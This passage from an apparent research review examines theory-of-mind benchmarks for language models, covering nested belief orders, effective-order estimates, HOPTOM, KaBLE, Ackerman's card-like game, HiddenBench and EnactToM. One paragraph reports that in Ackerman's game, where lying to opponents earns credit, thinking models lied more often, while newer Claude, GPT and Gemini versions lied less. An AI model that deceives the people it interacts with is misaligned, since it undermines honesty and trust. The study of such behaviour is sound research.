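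Street and colleagues count the respondent's own mental state as the first order, so they classify "Amy thinks the cake is in the oven" as second-order. You and colleagues found that the statements published as fifth- and sixth-order contain only three or four nested layers, partly because the published count also includes mental states that are listed side by side rather than nested. The table shows the scores by published order alongside You and colleagues' estimates of effective order.

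| Published order | GPT-4 | Flan-PaLM | Adults | Mean effective order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 96 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 95 | 95 | 93 | 1.07 |
| 4 | 73 | 79 | 82 | 1.50 |
| 5 | 82 | 77 | 98 | 1.50 |
| 6 | 93 | 71 | 82 | 2.00 |

No statement had an effective order above three. In 10 of the 21 true statements with at least three layers, the story states the nested mental state outright, so the respondent only has to recognise it. These estimates are less certain than those for the computer-generated tests, because the stories have no event logs and You and colleagues used a language model to match beliefs with events. The statements also cover wishes, intentions and emotions, which don't always depend on a particular event.

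The evidence that GPT-4 outperformed adults at the sixth order is weak. Each order had only 14 different statements, each tested under four conditions, so GPT-4's 11-point lead amounts to about one and a half statements. Street and colleagues found no significant difference at that order. The only significant difference between GPT-4 and adults was at the fifth order, where adults did better.

The human scores are also unusual because Street and colleagues took the majority verdict on each statement as the human answer. They collected 29,259 responses, one per participant, and if 60% of people judged a statement correctly, it counted as correct. This probably makes the scores higher than a typical adult would achieve, and so harder for GPT-4 to match. GPT-4 roughly matched adults' collective judgement, but the statements' nesting was much shallower than labelled, so the study doesn't establish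 human-level reasoning at the fifth or sixth order.

In their 2024 preprint, Street and colleagues interpreted the results as evidence of reasoning that goes beyond superficial statistical relationships. They were more cautious in the 2026 journal version, accepting that statistical shortcuts might explain success on such tasks and that the results may not carry over to dialogue or to interactions between agents.

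### "James knows that Mary knows"

Some second-order questions involve no events. The KaBLE benchmark, introduced in *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024), includes statements of the form "James knows that Mary knows that *p*", where *p* is a general claim about the world. Each question is about whether *p* is true, whether Mary knows it, or whether James knows it.

The statement "James knows that Mary knows *p*" implies that Mary knows *p* and that *p* is true, because people can only know what is true. James also knows *p* if he draws the obvious conclusion from what he knows about Mary. The benchmark accepts both "yes" and "undeterminable" for James, which allows for the possibility that he doesn't draw that conclusion. According to the leaderboard for *Belief in the Machine*, some models did well when asked whether Mary knows *p*, but accuracy dropped significantly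 when they were asked whether *p* is true or whether James knows it. These errors concern the meaning of "know", because what James knows is given in the statement and the models don't have to work out what he had access to.

The leaderboard covers 24 models, including early thinking models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1. Its summary describes them all together, so it may understate what the newer ones can do.

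Later work on KaBLE has focused on simpler questions about the user's own beliefs, such as "I believe that *p*. Do I believe that *p*?" Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, tested ten open-weight models on these questions. When *p* was false, the models confirmed the belief only 48.3% of the time, averaged over four ways of expressing it, such as "I think" and "I suppose". Telling the models not to check the facts raised this to 80.7%. They had often been answering whether *p* was true instead of whether the user believed it. This can't explain the errors about James and Mary, because KaBLE scores those questions only when *p* is true, so a model that checked the facts would correctly say "yes".

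*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* by Steele, Wen and Han (2026) includes a short test of nested belief. The model reads that Ben thinks a cup is blue and that Anna knows it is red, then has to say what colour Anna thinks Ben thinks it is. A model with about 3 billion parameters chose the right colour only 28% of the time, worse than guessing between the two, because it tended to give the real colour. However, a model can pass by repeating Ben's belief, as in the absence story. The text also doesn't state that Anna knows what Ben thinks.

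### Questions that depend on every layer

You et al. built HOPTOM, a benchmark whose main questions all have full effective order. Before writing each story, they decided who would have access to each event and who would know about that access. The plots include late arrivals, inattentive bystanders, secret observers, lies and honest mistakes. Some questions return to an earlier agent, such as what Amy thinks Ben thinks Amy thinks.

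The 200 stories come from ten basic plots. Each plot has ten versions with different names, settings and objects, and each version appears as both a narrative and a dialogue. Every story has five certified questions, one at each order from first to fifth, in which each added layer requires the reader to go back to an earlier event, as in the window story. Every story also has four control questions that mention just as many agents but are easier to answer. Most controls depend on fewer distinct events, and the rest have the same answer as a simpler question. Models answer in their own words, so they can't get help from a list of options.

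The table gives the percentage of certified questions answered correctly. The four named models answered without extended thinking. The scores for step-by-step prompting cover only the narratives.

| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 92.0 | 62.0 | 58.5 | 32.5 | 36.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.5 | 33.0 | 42.5 | 16.0 | 21.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.5 | 34.5 | 41.0 | 17.0 | 16.0 |
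| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60.0 | 49.0 | 32.5 | 14.5 | 14.0 |
| Average of the four | 73.5 | 44.6 | 43.6 | 20.0 | 21.9 |
| Average, told to reason step by step | 90.3 | 62.0 | 49.8 | 39.3 | 34.8 |
| Average, thinking enabled | – | – | – | 60.5 | 57.9 |
| People, unable to reread the story | 58.3 | 31.7 | 58.3 | 6.7 | 11.7 |

When they answered without thinking first, three of the four models did about as well on fourth-order questions as random guessing among the story's locations. Each story mentions at least six possible answers, so a random guess would be right at most 17% of the time.

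With thinking enabled, the average tripled at fourth order and rose almost as much at fifth. Most failures under direct prompting therefore seem to come from working through several layers without writing anything down. Thinking models still got about four in ten of these questions wrong, a high error rate for stories that contain all the necessary information. On the same fourth-order questions, Lei et al.'s method averaged 45.0% with these four models, despite its perfect score on Hi-ToM with other models. You et al. ran the closed models in September 2026, and stronger ones have come out since.

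Claude Opus 5.5's results suggest that the open-ended format lowers some scores for reasons unrelated to nesting. When You and colleagues gave the models seven options, Claude Opus 5.5's accuracy on the certified questions in the narratives rose from 35.2% to 89.2%. GPT-6 Sol's barely changed, Gemini 3 Flash's rose by 11 points, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's fell slightly. A model can sometimes eliminate wrong options, but these came from the same story and could include the answers to shallower questions, so elimination alone probably doesn't explain a 54-point gain. When answering in its own words, Claude Opus 5.5 also did slightly worse on the controls than on the certified questions, and it missed 30% of the first-order questions. It probably understood the stories much better than its open-ended scores imply, although the results don't show why those scores were so low.

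Performance also changes less smoothly across orders than it would if only depth mattered. Models did about as well at third order as at second, and people did much better. All 200 questions at each order come from the same ten plots, so one or two confusing plots could shift an average considerably. To explain the slight rise at fifth order in two of the models, You et al. suggest that a model that names an early location may be right by luck, because the deepest layer of a certified question usually depends on one of the earliest events in the story.

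### How people did

Twenty people from an online survey panel in China each read three of the stories and answered all nine questions about each. Overall, they answered 33.3% of the certified questions correctly. At fourth order, they gave only four correct answers out of 60.

These scores are a poor measure of how well people reason about nested beliefs, because the participants couldn't reread a story while answering, whereas the models had the whole text available. The participants got only 58.3% of the first-order questions right, so many had probably forgotten or misunderstood what happened. In Street and colleagues' study, hiding the story made no significant difference to people's answers, but those participants had just read a short story twice and had to judge only one statement, which is much easier than remembering a complicated plot through nine questions.

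The comparison between certified questions and controls is more informative, because the same people answered both under the same conditions.

| Order | Certified | Control |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 31.7 | 76.7 |
| 3rd | 58.3 | 55.0 |
| 4th | 6.7 | 41.7 |
| 5th | 11.7 | 11.7 |

At second and fourth order, people did far better on questions that had an easier route to the answer, even though the wording was just as deeply nested. This supports You and colleagues' argument that tests which count only the agents named in a question can exaggerate how well people or models handle nesting. There was no gap at third order, which is unexplained, and at fifth order people got so few answers right that there was little room for one. GPT-6 Sol showed a smaller difference in the same direction at fourth order, while the other three models did poorly on both kinds of question.

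### Evidence for the wrong perspective

You et al. examined the errors of two open-weight models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B, which answered without thinking. On second-order questions, most wrong answers gave the last-named agent's own belief. In the window story, this would mean answering "the cupboard", where Ben really thinks the cake is. On fourth-order questions, 75% of Gemma's wrong answers and 50% of Qwen3's would have been correct for a version of the question with fewer levels of nesting. In the window story, a similar error would be answering "the oven", where Amy thinks the cake is.

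Those percentages are less striking than they look. A fourth-order question has three shallower versions. If a story mentions six locations and all four questions have different answers, a model picking a wrong location at random would give the answer to a shallower version 60% of the time. Gemma's figure is higher than 60%, but Qwen3's isn't.

Stronger evidence comes from an experiment that tested which parts of the story the answers depended on. The researchers blocked a model from using one paragraph while it processed the question and answered, then measured how much less likely its original answer became. The table gives the average drop in nats, a logarithmic unit. A drop of 1 makes the answer about 2.7 times less likely, and a drop of 12 makes it about 160,000 times less likely.

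| Original answer | Hidden paragraph | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Settles the full question | 16.7 | 12.1 |
| Correct | Settles a shallower version | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Wrong, matches a shallower version | Settles that shallower version | 12.6 | 11.2 |
| Wrong, matches a shallower version | Settles the full question | 0.01 | 0.13 |

When the models gave the answer to a shallower question, hiding the paragraph they should have used made almost no difference, so they had barely used it, rather than weighed it and misread it. You et al. conclude that the models select evidence for the wrong perspective. The experiment doesn't explain why, since a model that answers "the oven" is bound to depend on the paragraph that mentions the oven.

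The experiment also doesn't show that correct answers depend on only one event. The researchers blocked a paragraph only while the model was processing the question and answer. By then, the model could already have carried information about who was watching into another part of the story.

The models also often answered correctly because a simpler question happened to have the same answer. On certified questions of second order and above, Gemma got 64% right and Qwen3 56% when there was such a simpler question, but both got 10% when there wasn't. Full effective order is therefore not enough to make a question a good test, and the absence story shows why.

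In another experiment, You and colleagues took pairs of third-order questions that differed in one agent and transplanted the model's internal numbers from one question to the other. Information about the changed agent passed directly from that agent's name to the end of the question, with little sign of passing through the other agents' names. This suggests that the models don't build each belief on the one before as they move along the chain of names, although You and colleagues can't rule out nested representations elsewhere. A preliminary result from Steele and colleagues is consistent with this. In the model they examined, nested beliefs used the same internal store as simple ones, but a different mechanism selected which belief to read.

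Looking up the answer is easy once the right records exist. You et al. wrote a short program to do this lookup as part of HOPTRACE, their method for improving models' answers. Given correct records of who had access to each event and who knew about that access, the program answered all 90 questions about the ten basic plots correctly. With records that the models had made from the stories, it answered 73.1% correctly.

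## How more agents, more facts and more changes of position affect accuracy

A program with correct records can answer deeply nested questions without a mistake, so much of the difficulty is in keeping the records. If a record has one entry for each agent's view of each fact, *n* agents and *m* facts require *n* × *m* first-order entries. A second-order entry holds one agent's view of another agent's view of a fact, so there are *n* × (*n* − 1) × *m* of them. Each further order multiplies the number by *n* − 1.

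| Agents | Facts | First-order entries | Second-order entries | Third-order entries | Possible worlds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 12 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 12 | 24 | 4 |
| 10 | 2 | 20 | 180 | 1,620 | 4 |
| 10 | 5 | 50 | 450 | 4,050 | 32 |

The last column is 2ᵐ, the number of ways *m* yes-or-no facts could turn out. Doubling the number of facts doubles the number of entries, and doubling the number of agents more than quadruples the number of second-order entries. The number of worlds grows with the number of facts, but adding an agent doesn't increase it unless the worlds also differ in what the agents know.

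A single move can affect a large part of the record. Suppose ten people all know where a cup is. Four of them leave, and the other six watch somebody move it. Six first-order entries change, and the four absent people's entries become false. Of the 90 second-order entries about the cup, the 30 that hold one witness's view of another witness change. Another 24 become false because the absent people still think the witnesses believe the cup is in its old place. The remaining 36 stay correct.

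Answering one question takes much less work than this, because a reader who knows the question can look for the few events that settle it. The full count matters more for an assistant that has to be ready for any question about anyone. Many entries are also identical. *Explore Theory of Mind* generated random stories with two to four people and two to four moves of an object. In at least 78% of them, the answers to first- and second-order questions never depended on which person the question was about. Adding people and moves at random can therefore make a story longer without making the people's knowledge differ.

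Longer stories may be harder simply because they contain more text. *A Notion of Complexity for Theory of Mind via Discrete World Models* (2024) addresses this by basing a problem's complexity on what a solver has to track and discounting objects irrelevant to the question. By that measure, ten more sentences about an umbrella don't make a question about a coin more complex. An experiment can test whether models' accuracy follows this measure by adding irrelevant events in one condition and relevant changes in another.

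### A game of asking, telling and passing

*Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) includes such an experiment, which uses a text game. The model plays A, who teams up with B against C and D. The players start in a room with a bag, a box and a basket, each of which can hold one object. They put objects in these containers, move them, and leave and re-enter the room. Players in the room know everything that happens there, while players outside know only who enters and leaves.

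At the end, the model learns which player must name the contents of one container. A correct answer earns that player's team one point. Before the answer, the model can ask a player what is in a container, tell a player what is in one, or pass. Each question or statement reduces the score by half a point, and players may lie. The model therefore has to act on what it thinks each player knows, without being asked to describe it.

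| Task | Who will answer | When to pass | What to do otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-knowledge | The model | It saw the last change and stayed in the room | Ask B, if the model left while others stayed |
| Teammate's knowledge | B | B saw the last change and stayed in the room | Tell B, if B missed a change |
| True or false belief | B | B left but still has a true belief | Tell B, if B's belief is now false |
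| Teammate or opponent | Varies | Only an opponent could supply or use the information | Ask or tell B |

In the last task, lying to an opponent who has to answer also counts as correct. The game had 26 scenarios, and the tasks were balanced so that a model that always gave the same plausible answer would score 50%. Ackerman tested 28 models released since May 2024 on ten versions of each scenario. Ten people recruited through online channels about AI alignment saw each scenario once. They were probably more attentive than average, and Ackerman uses their consistently high scores only as evidence that the game is clear and playable.

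Without thinking, recent models matched people on tasks about what the teammate knew, but none did notably better than chance on tasks about their own knowledge. With thinking, even older models did well on the tasks about the teammate, several recent models reached human level on the tasks about their own knowledge, and the best models were nearly perfect on all the tasks.

In Ackerman's follow-up data, GPT-4o scored 90% on the teammate's knowledge and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 77%, both without thinking. These scores show that Ackerman overgeneralizes in reporting that nonthinking models older than GPT-5, released in August 2025, failed every task.

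The most common mistake of nonthinking models was telling someone something unnecessarily. In one scenario, C puts an orange in the bag while everyone watches, then B leaves, then C leaves. B will have to name what is in the bag. Without thinking, Claude Opus 4.6 gave up half a point to tell B about the orange. With thinking, it inferred that B had seen the orange go in, and passed.

Ackerman ran two follow-up experiments to find out where the nonthinking models went wrong. One replaced the story with a list of what each player knew or believed and left the rest of the game unchanged. In the other, the models read the usual story but answered a direct question instead of choosing an action. The table gives average percentages for seven of the more capable models. The direct-question averages exclude Claude Sonnet 4.5, which didn't follow the answer format.

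| Task | Story, choose an action | List of states, choose an action | Story, direct question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-knowledge | 53.2 | 91.9 | 61.5 |
| Teammate's knowledge | 89.3 | 98.1 | 95.0 |
| True or false belief | 64.3 | 97.4 | 99.7 |
| Teammate or opponent | 60.9 | 76.6 | – |
| Deceiving an opponent | 14.8 | 28.6 | – |

The list helped these models a great deal, so they could usually choose the right action once they had the relevant states. That fits Ackerman's view that they have trouble deriving the states in a usable form. The seven weakest models still available gained much less. Their average on the teammate's knowledge rose only from 44.0% to 51.7%, so they often couldn't work out what to do even with a correct record.

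The 99.7% in the third row is accuracy on the direct question of what B believed was in the container, which Ackerman scored only on scenarios where that belief was false. In the game, the models mostly went wrong when B's belief was true and they should have passed, so we can't tell from the 99.7% whether they knew in those cases that B was right.

The last row covers scenarios in which an opponent has to answer. The best move is to lie if the opponent believes the truth and to pass if the opponent is already wrong. Lying loses half a point but could make the other team lose a whole one. Thinking models were much better at telling these cases apart. They also lied more often overall, although the most recent Claude, GPT and Gemini versions in the study lied less than their predecessors. Ackerman suggests that the way developers train the models' character may explain the decline.

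### Knowing what one has missed

The self-knowledge result is the most striking in Ackerman's study, but it depends on how the model understands the game. In a typical scenario, C puts an apple in the box, the model's character leaves while the others stay, and the model will have to name what is in the box. The intended answer is to ask B, since somebody could have moved the apple. Let *p* be the probability that nobody did, and suppose that B would answer honestly:

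```
Ask B, then answer:        1 - 0.5 = 0.5 points
Pass, then say "apple":    p points on average
```

Asking is the better choice only if *p* is below one half. The rules don't specify how often players move things, and nothing in the story suggests that anyone has. A model that follows the usual convention that things stay where they were last seen should therefore pass. In one printed example, DeepSeek-R1 made almost exactly this comparison, passed, and got no credit. Five of the seven models in the follow-up scored 50.0% when reading the story, the score a model would get by passing every time.

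The direct question avoids this problem, so it gives better evidence of a real weakness. It asks whether the model knows "for certain" what the container holds now, so points and probabilities don't matter. The models averaged only 61.5%. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 each got 52.5%, and the best, Gemini 3 Flash, got 77.5%.

It is less clear that the weakness is specific to the model's own knowledge, because the stories also differ in what they mention. When B lacks knowledge in these scenarios, the story describes the change that B missed, but when the model's character lacks knowledge, the story describes no change and the model has to realise that one could have happened. A fairer comparison would be to ask the model whether B knows for certain what is in a box after leaving other people alone with it, in a story that mentions no change.

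The list of states supports this reading. For a character who had left, it included the sentence "Things can happen while you are out of the room." Six of the seven models then got every self-knowledge scenario right, so they could evidently act on the possibility of an unseen change once it was in the text. The models Yang and colleagues tested improved similarly when prompted to consider what the characters knew.

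Thinking gives a model a chance to raise the possibility itself. Ackerman found that models did better on self-knowledge when they called the player "I" rather than "you" in their reasoning, but only up to a point. Models that used "I" very often also tended to state repeatedly that they knew the answer. These are correlations, so the wording may result from better reasoning rather than cause it.

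### Extra events and extra transitions

To test the effect of load, Ackerman wrote new versions of the scenarios. One comparison added events but kept the number of epistemic state transitions the same, and the other added transitions but not events. For example, while B is out of the room, one move can make B's belief false and a later move can make it true again. A player who stops tracking after the first move will waste half a point telling B something B already believes.

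Extra events had small and inconsistent effects on nonthinking models. Across 22 such models, average accuracy on the teammate's knowledge was 68.1% with the original scenarios and 70.2% with the longer ones. The length of these stories therefore can't explain the models' mistakes, at least over the modest range Ackerman tested. Extra transitions did lower accuracy on the tasks about the teammate's knowledge and beliefs, among the models that could otherwise do those tasks.

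Thinking models were also less accurate when they had more transitions to track, but unlike nonthinking models, they were affected by irrelevant events too. Ackerman attributes this to the additional text, which gives them more opportunities to confuse themselves. For example, a thinking model may discuss a brick in another container at length and draw a wrong conclusion from it, where a nonthinking model can ignore the brick.

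Neither kind of load affected thinking models' accuracy on self-knowledge. Ackerman takes this as tentative evidence that they don't solve that task by tracking mental states as the story unfolds. A simpler possible explanation is that the model only has to check whether its character was outside at the end while others were inside, and extra moves don't make that check longer.

Ackerman concludes that the successful models were tracking what others believed. This is plausible, but a move that changes B's belief from true to false usually also changes the contents of the container in question, so the model has more to track even if it ignores B. A third set of scenarios, in which B watches all the additional moves of the same object, would separate the two explanations.

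### Changes of position

Some tests measure how well models track repeated moves without having to track what anyone knows. Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar (2025), in *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models*, placed three characters in a line and had pairs of them swap places up to ten times. The models then had to determine whether one character was to the left or right of another, so guessing would be right about half the time. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

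| Swaps | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 95 | 54 | 48 | 45 | 53 |
| Llama 3 70B | 100 | 82 | 54 | 66 | 52 |
| Llama 3 70B, told to write out its reasoning | 96 | 86 | 88 | 90 | 84 |
| GPT-4o | 90 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

GPT-3.5's accuracy was at chance after one swap, and Llama 3 70B's was after two. With written reasoning, Llama's accuracy stayed fairly steady at 72% to 90%, presumably because it could record each new arrangement before moving on to the next swap. GPT-4o made almost no mistakes at any number of swaps tested. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so ten moves among three characters should be easy for current ones.

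This partly answers the objection to Ackerman's conclusion. GPT-4o could follow ten swaps almost perfectly, yet it scored only 63% on true and false beliefs in the game, where the scenarios seldom had more than a few moves, so tracking the objects probably wasn't its main problem there. Tracking can still be a problem in other tests. The stories in *Explore Theory of Mind* came from a search for plots that would make a particular model fail. On those stories, GPT-4o got 58% of questions right when the answer depended on which character's view the question was about, but only 37% when every character would have given the same answer.

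The timing of moves could matter as well as their number. If Bob sees Alice go into one room and she later goes to another without his knowledge, a model asked where Bob thinks she is might give her latest location because the story mentioned it last. Getachew and Saparov (2025), in *Language Models Might Not Understand You*, tested this with computer-generated stories of 100 events, varying how many events separated the move Bob saw from the one he missed. They found no significant evidence of this recency bias across six models. Nguyen and colleagues did find a preference for recent information, but they asked about beliefs that an agent had since given up, whereas Bob still holds his.

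The most common wrong location was the first place where the two characters had met. In many failures, the models gave no location. GPT-4 often replied that it didn't have enough information, and DeepSeek-R1 often ran out of room for its reasoning while going back over the story. Twelve students who answered questions about the same kind of story averaged 96%.

Getachew and Saparov also used the stories to compare tracking events with understanding beliefs. They asked either "Where does Bob think Charlie thinks Alice is?" or where Alice went when Bob and Charlie were in the same room as her. Both questions have the same answer, which depends on the same event. Every model they compared, including GPT-5.4, did worse on the question about beliefs. However, the second question contains a large hint because it specifies which event to look for. To answer the first, a model has to work out that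 the answer depends on the last meeting.

### More agents

Getachew and Saparov also ran one of the few experiments that varied the number of agents while holding story length fixed. In stories of 100 events, adding characters barely affected how well GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 answered first-order questions, and it markedly improved GPT-4's performance on the matching question about events.

The counting at the start of this section explains why this isn't so surprising. Adding characters creates many more entries, but a question about Bob and Alice concerns only one entry. If the number of events stays the same, more characters also means fewer events for each. *Explore Theory of Mind* gives this as a possible reason for its results with two to four people and two to four important actions. Stories with more actions were about as hard or harder, while stories with more people were about as hard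 or easier. The software searched for stories that each model would get wrong, so these results describe unusually difficult stories.

More agents should matter more when they interact with one another. In *Spontaneous High-Order Generalization in Neural Theory-of-Mind Networks*, Wang and Wang (2025) tested this with small language models trained from scratch. The main one had only 0.37 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). They trained it only to answer first-order questions about characters, objects and containers, which it did almost perfectly. They then gave it second- and third-order questions about similar scenes. With three containers, guessing would score 33.3%.

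| Characters | Interactions between characters | Second-order accuracy | Third-order accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 78.7 | 69.3 |
| 5 | 6 | 70.0 | 64.1 |
| 6 | 7 | 65.9 | 63.6 |
| 6 | 8 | 61.9 | 57.4 |
| 6 | 9 | 55.8 | 45.7 |

Wang and Wang conclude that more characters and more interactions both make the task harder, but their results establish only the effect of interactions. In the last three rows, the number of characters stays at six, so the decline must come from the interactions. In the first three rows, characters and interactions increase together. Going from five characters to six, with one more interaction, lowered second-order accuracy by 4.1 points, while adding one interaction among six characters lowered it by 4.0. The extra character may therefore have made no difference.

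Adding a fourth container hardly changed second-order accuracy, although it lowered chance accuracy to 25%. Its effect on third-order accuracy varied more and had no consistent direction. The order of the question mattered much more. In every configuration, accuracy fell more from first to second order than from second to third. Larger networks did better, scoring above 80% on second- and third-order questions at about one billion parameters.

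The network clearly did better than guessing, but it may not have learned to nest beliefs. Wang and Wang compared their results only with random guessing, which can't rule out the shortcuts that You and colleagues found in other tests. Their network also had almost none of the knowledge and training of a commercial model, so its results shouldn't be used to predict how a commercial model would do.

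Card games test larger groups in a more natural setting, but they change several things at once. In Hanabi, a cooperative game, players see everyone's cards except their own and give one another clues. Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, had 17 models play it in teams of two to five copies of the same model, with ten games per team size. The best reasoning models tended to score lower in larger teams, though DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were slight exceptions under one prompt each.

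A larger team has more hands to track, but each player also sees more cards and waits longer between turns. In these games, the software showed each player what the others knew about their own cards. Because the software did much of the tracking, the lower scores probably reflect the difficulty of coordinating more than the difficulty of working out who knew what.

No published experiment seems to have tested the strongest models of late 2026 while varying only the number of agents. Gabay and colleagues' muddy children puzzles always had ten agents, so they don't show how accuracy changes with that number either. The evidence on depth is much clearer, because You and colleagues asked questions of every order about the same stories.

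### Groups that have to pool what they know

Adding agents has a much larger effect when every agent is a separate model with its own information. Li, Naito and Shirado (2026) studied this in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* with HiddenBench, a set of 65 group decisions. Each group must choose the best of several options. Every member receives shared facts that favour a wrong option, plus a piece of information that nobody else has. The group can identify the right option only by combining these individual pieces, and the members don't know that their information differs.

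In one task, four agents choose whether to evacuate to a hill, a town or a city. All four know that the city is ready to take people in and that a bridge leads there. Only one knows that the river is just below the bridge, and only one knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. Either fact alone seems manageable, but together they rule out the bridge. The hill is the right choice, although everyone has heard that a mudslide is blocking its walking trails.

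Across 15 models, groups chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, while a single agent given all the facts did so 80.7% of the time. Groups of Gemini 2.5 Pro copies did best, at 67.1%, but the same model scored 98.1% when it had all the facts from the start. On three of the tasks, human groups also did worse, scoring 38.5% after discussion compared with 60.4% for people given all the information.

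Li and colleagues tested different group sizes with GPT-4.1.

| Agents | Tasks | Correct before discussion | Correct after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 16.7% | 51.4% |
| 4 | 58 | 7.2% | 32.1% |
| 5 | 5 | 11.6% | 18.0% |
| 6 | 5 | 8.7% | 28.3% |
| 7 | 5 | 1.7% | 2.3% |

Discussion helped groups of three a great deal and groups of seven hardly at all. The benefit didn't decline smoothly as groups grew, and the sizes can't be compared exactly because each size had its own tasks, with only five for the three largest sizes. A few unusually hard tasks could account for much of the result at seven. Still, there is good reason to expect some decline, since a larger group has more separate pieces of information to share, and leaving out one crucial piece can lead to a wrong decision.

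Li and colleagues attribute the failures to agents not reasoning about what others might know but haven't said. In their further tests on three tasks, groups of four GPT-4.1 agents normally chose correctly 23.3% of the time. Telling the agents that their information might differ raised this to 36.7%, and telling them to share everything raised it to 46.7%. When each agent had to disclose all its facts in the first round, accuracy reached 96.7%. With an extra agent that summarised the discussion after every round, accuracy was 10.0%.

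The agents could therefore use the facts well once somebody had mentioned them. But they failed to mention them, and often agreed on an option before the important facts came up. Making one of the four agents argue against the others raised accuracy to 49.2%, probably because it delayed agreement.

Pooling information in a group, as HiddenBench requires, is a different problem from following a story about many agents. A model reading the coin story has all the information and must keep track of who knows what, so that it doesn't credit Cara with knowing what Ana told Ben. Each agent in a HiddenBench group starts with only part of the information, and can do its part by reporting everything it has, without thinking about what the others know. Conversely, a model that could state perfectly who knew what in a finished story might still fail to mention a crucial fact in a discussion. The fall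 from three agents to seven is useful evidence about how groups of models share information, but it doesn't measure how many characters a single model can track.

### More facts

The number of facts is the hardest of these factors to isolate, because more facts usually come with more objects, places and moves. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) uses five levels of difficulty, from one object that stays in one place to four objects in four places. Objects, places and movements increase together, so a drop in accuracy from one level to the next can't be attributed to any one of them. The participants also report where objects are, not what anyone knows about them.

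*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to systematically varying the number of facts for a fairly recent model. Models had to make characters hold specified beliefs, such as Ava wrongly believing that a clock is in a cupboard, by moving objects and sending characters in and out of rooms. Most tests had one to three of these goals, and GPT-5 also did tests with four and five. Every goal had to hold at the end.

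All six models and the human participants did worse with more goals. Slater and colleagues report that GPT-5 passed 350 of 440 tests involving false beliefs (80%) with up to three goals, but 140 of 240 (58%) with four or five. They also turned each test into a set of questions about a finished story, and the model had to answer every question correctly to pass. GPT-5's score fell less on this version, from 77% to 69%.

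Much of this decline would occur even if additional goals didn't make the others any harder. Suppose GPT-5 had a 90% chance of achieving each goal, regardless of how many there were. It would then achieve every goal in 81% of tests with two goals, 73% with three, 66% with four and 59% with five. GPT-5's actual results were close to these figures. The calculation is rough, because goals in the same test share rooms and characters and can interfere with one another, but it suggests that a large effect of overload is unlikely.

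The tests also don't isolate the number of facts. An added goal may or may not introduce new people, objects or rooms, and a goal about one person's belief about another adds a second-order entry as well as first-order ones. An experiment that isolated the number of facts would have to keep the people, the number of events and the kind of question the same, and vary only how many things the people could know about. It would also have to score each answer separately, because otherwise a model with a constant error rate per fact would appear to get worse as the number of facts increased.

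## Acting on what others know

An agent in the middle of a task has to notice for itself whose knowledge matters, whereas a question such as "Does Ben know where the coin is?" names the person and the fact to consider. Suppose Ana moves a coin from the red box to the blue box while Ben is away, then texts him to bring it to her. Unless she realizes that he doesn't know about the move and tells him, he will open the red box. Models often fail to consider what others know, judging by how much a reminder to do so helped them in Yang and colleagues' stories.

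Once Ana has noticed, she has to decide what to do. She can tell Ben where the coin is, ask whether he has heard, or wait, perhaps because Cara is on her way to him. Let *p* be the probability that Ben will find out in time without Ana's help, *L* the cost of his going to the wrong box, and *c* the cost of a message:

> Tell Ben if (1 − *p*) × *L* > *c*

If Ana gives up nothing by sending a message, she may as well tell Ben. If she can send only one all day, *c* is the value of whatever else she could have said, so she has to weigh what Ben doesn't know against what everyone else doesn't know. Asking him makes sense only if his answer could change what she does next. In Ackerman's game of asking, telling and passing, the mistakes nonthinking models made at this step were mostly telling people things they already knew.

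Ana also has to check that Ben read the message. If one text in ten goes unread, she should be 90% sure that he knows where the coin is. A reply would confirm that he does, but Ben can't be sure she has read it, and no number of further replies would make the coin's position common knowledge. One reply is enough here, because Ben can fetch the coin without knowing whether Ana saw his reply.

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models*, distinguish literal theory of mind, the ability to predict what others will do, from functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt to them. Most tests measure only the literal kind. This is reasonable for people, because we expect them to reason in much the same way when answering a question about a colleague as when working with him. Riemer and colleagues argue that language models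 lack this consistency, so a model's correct answer is a poor guide to what it will do.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives three possible reasons for a gap between knowing and doing. A model may lack the ability, it may have the ability but not use it spontaneously, or it may represent other agents' beliefs without connecting them to its choice of action. A reminder should help most in the second case.

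### Household tasks with private information

*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses 300 tasks in a simulated 3D household to compare what models say about their partners' knowledge with what they do about it. Nearly all the tasks involve two or three agents. Each agent has private information, such as which cabinet an object belongs on, and can't enter certain rooms. Every task limits the number of messages, and 57% also restrict who can write to whom. In half the tasks, agents have private aims as well as the shared one.

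The goals combine physical conditions with conditions about knowledge:

```
The bowl is on the table.
Agent 0 knows that agent 1 knows that the bowl is on the table.
The cabinet is open.
```

A language model wrote the tasks, and software checked that each had a solution. The software represents each piece of knowledge as a true-or-false fact. When agent 1 sees the bowl on the table, "agent 1 knows" becomes true. A message from agent 1 can make "agent 0 knows that agent 1 knows" true, but it uses up one of agent 1's messages. A standard planning program then searches for a sequence of moves, observations and messages that satisfies the whole goal. Each task also had a trial run in which every agent received everyone's private information, and Juneja and colleagues rejected the task if the agents still failed. Without this trial, 51% of the generated tasks would have been impossible.

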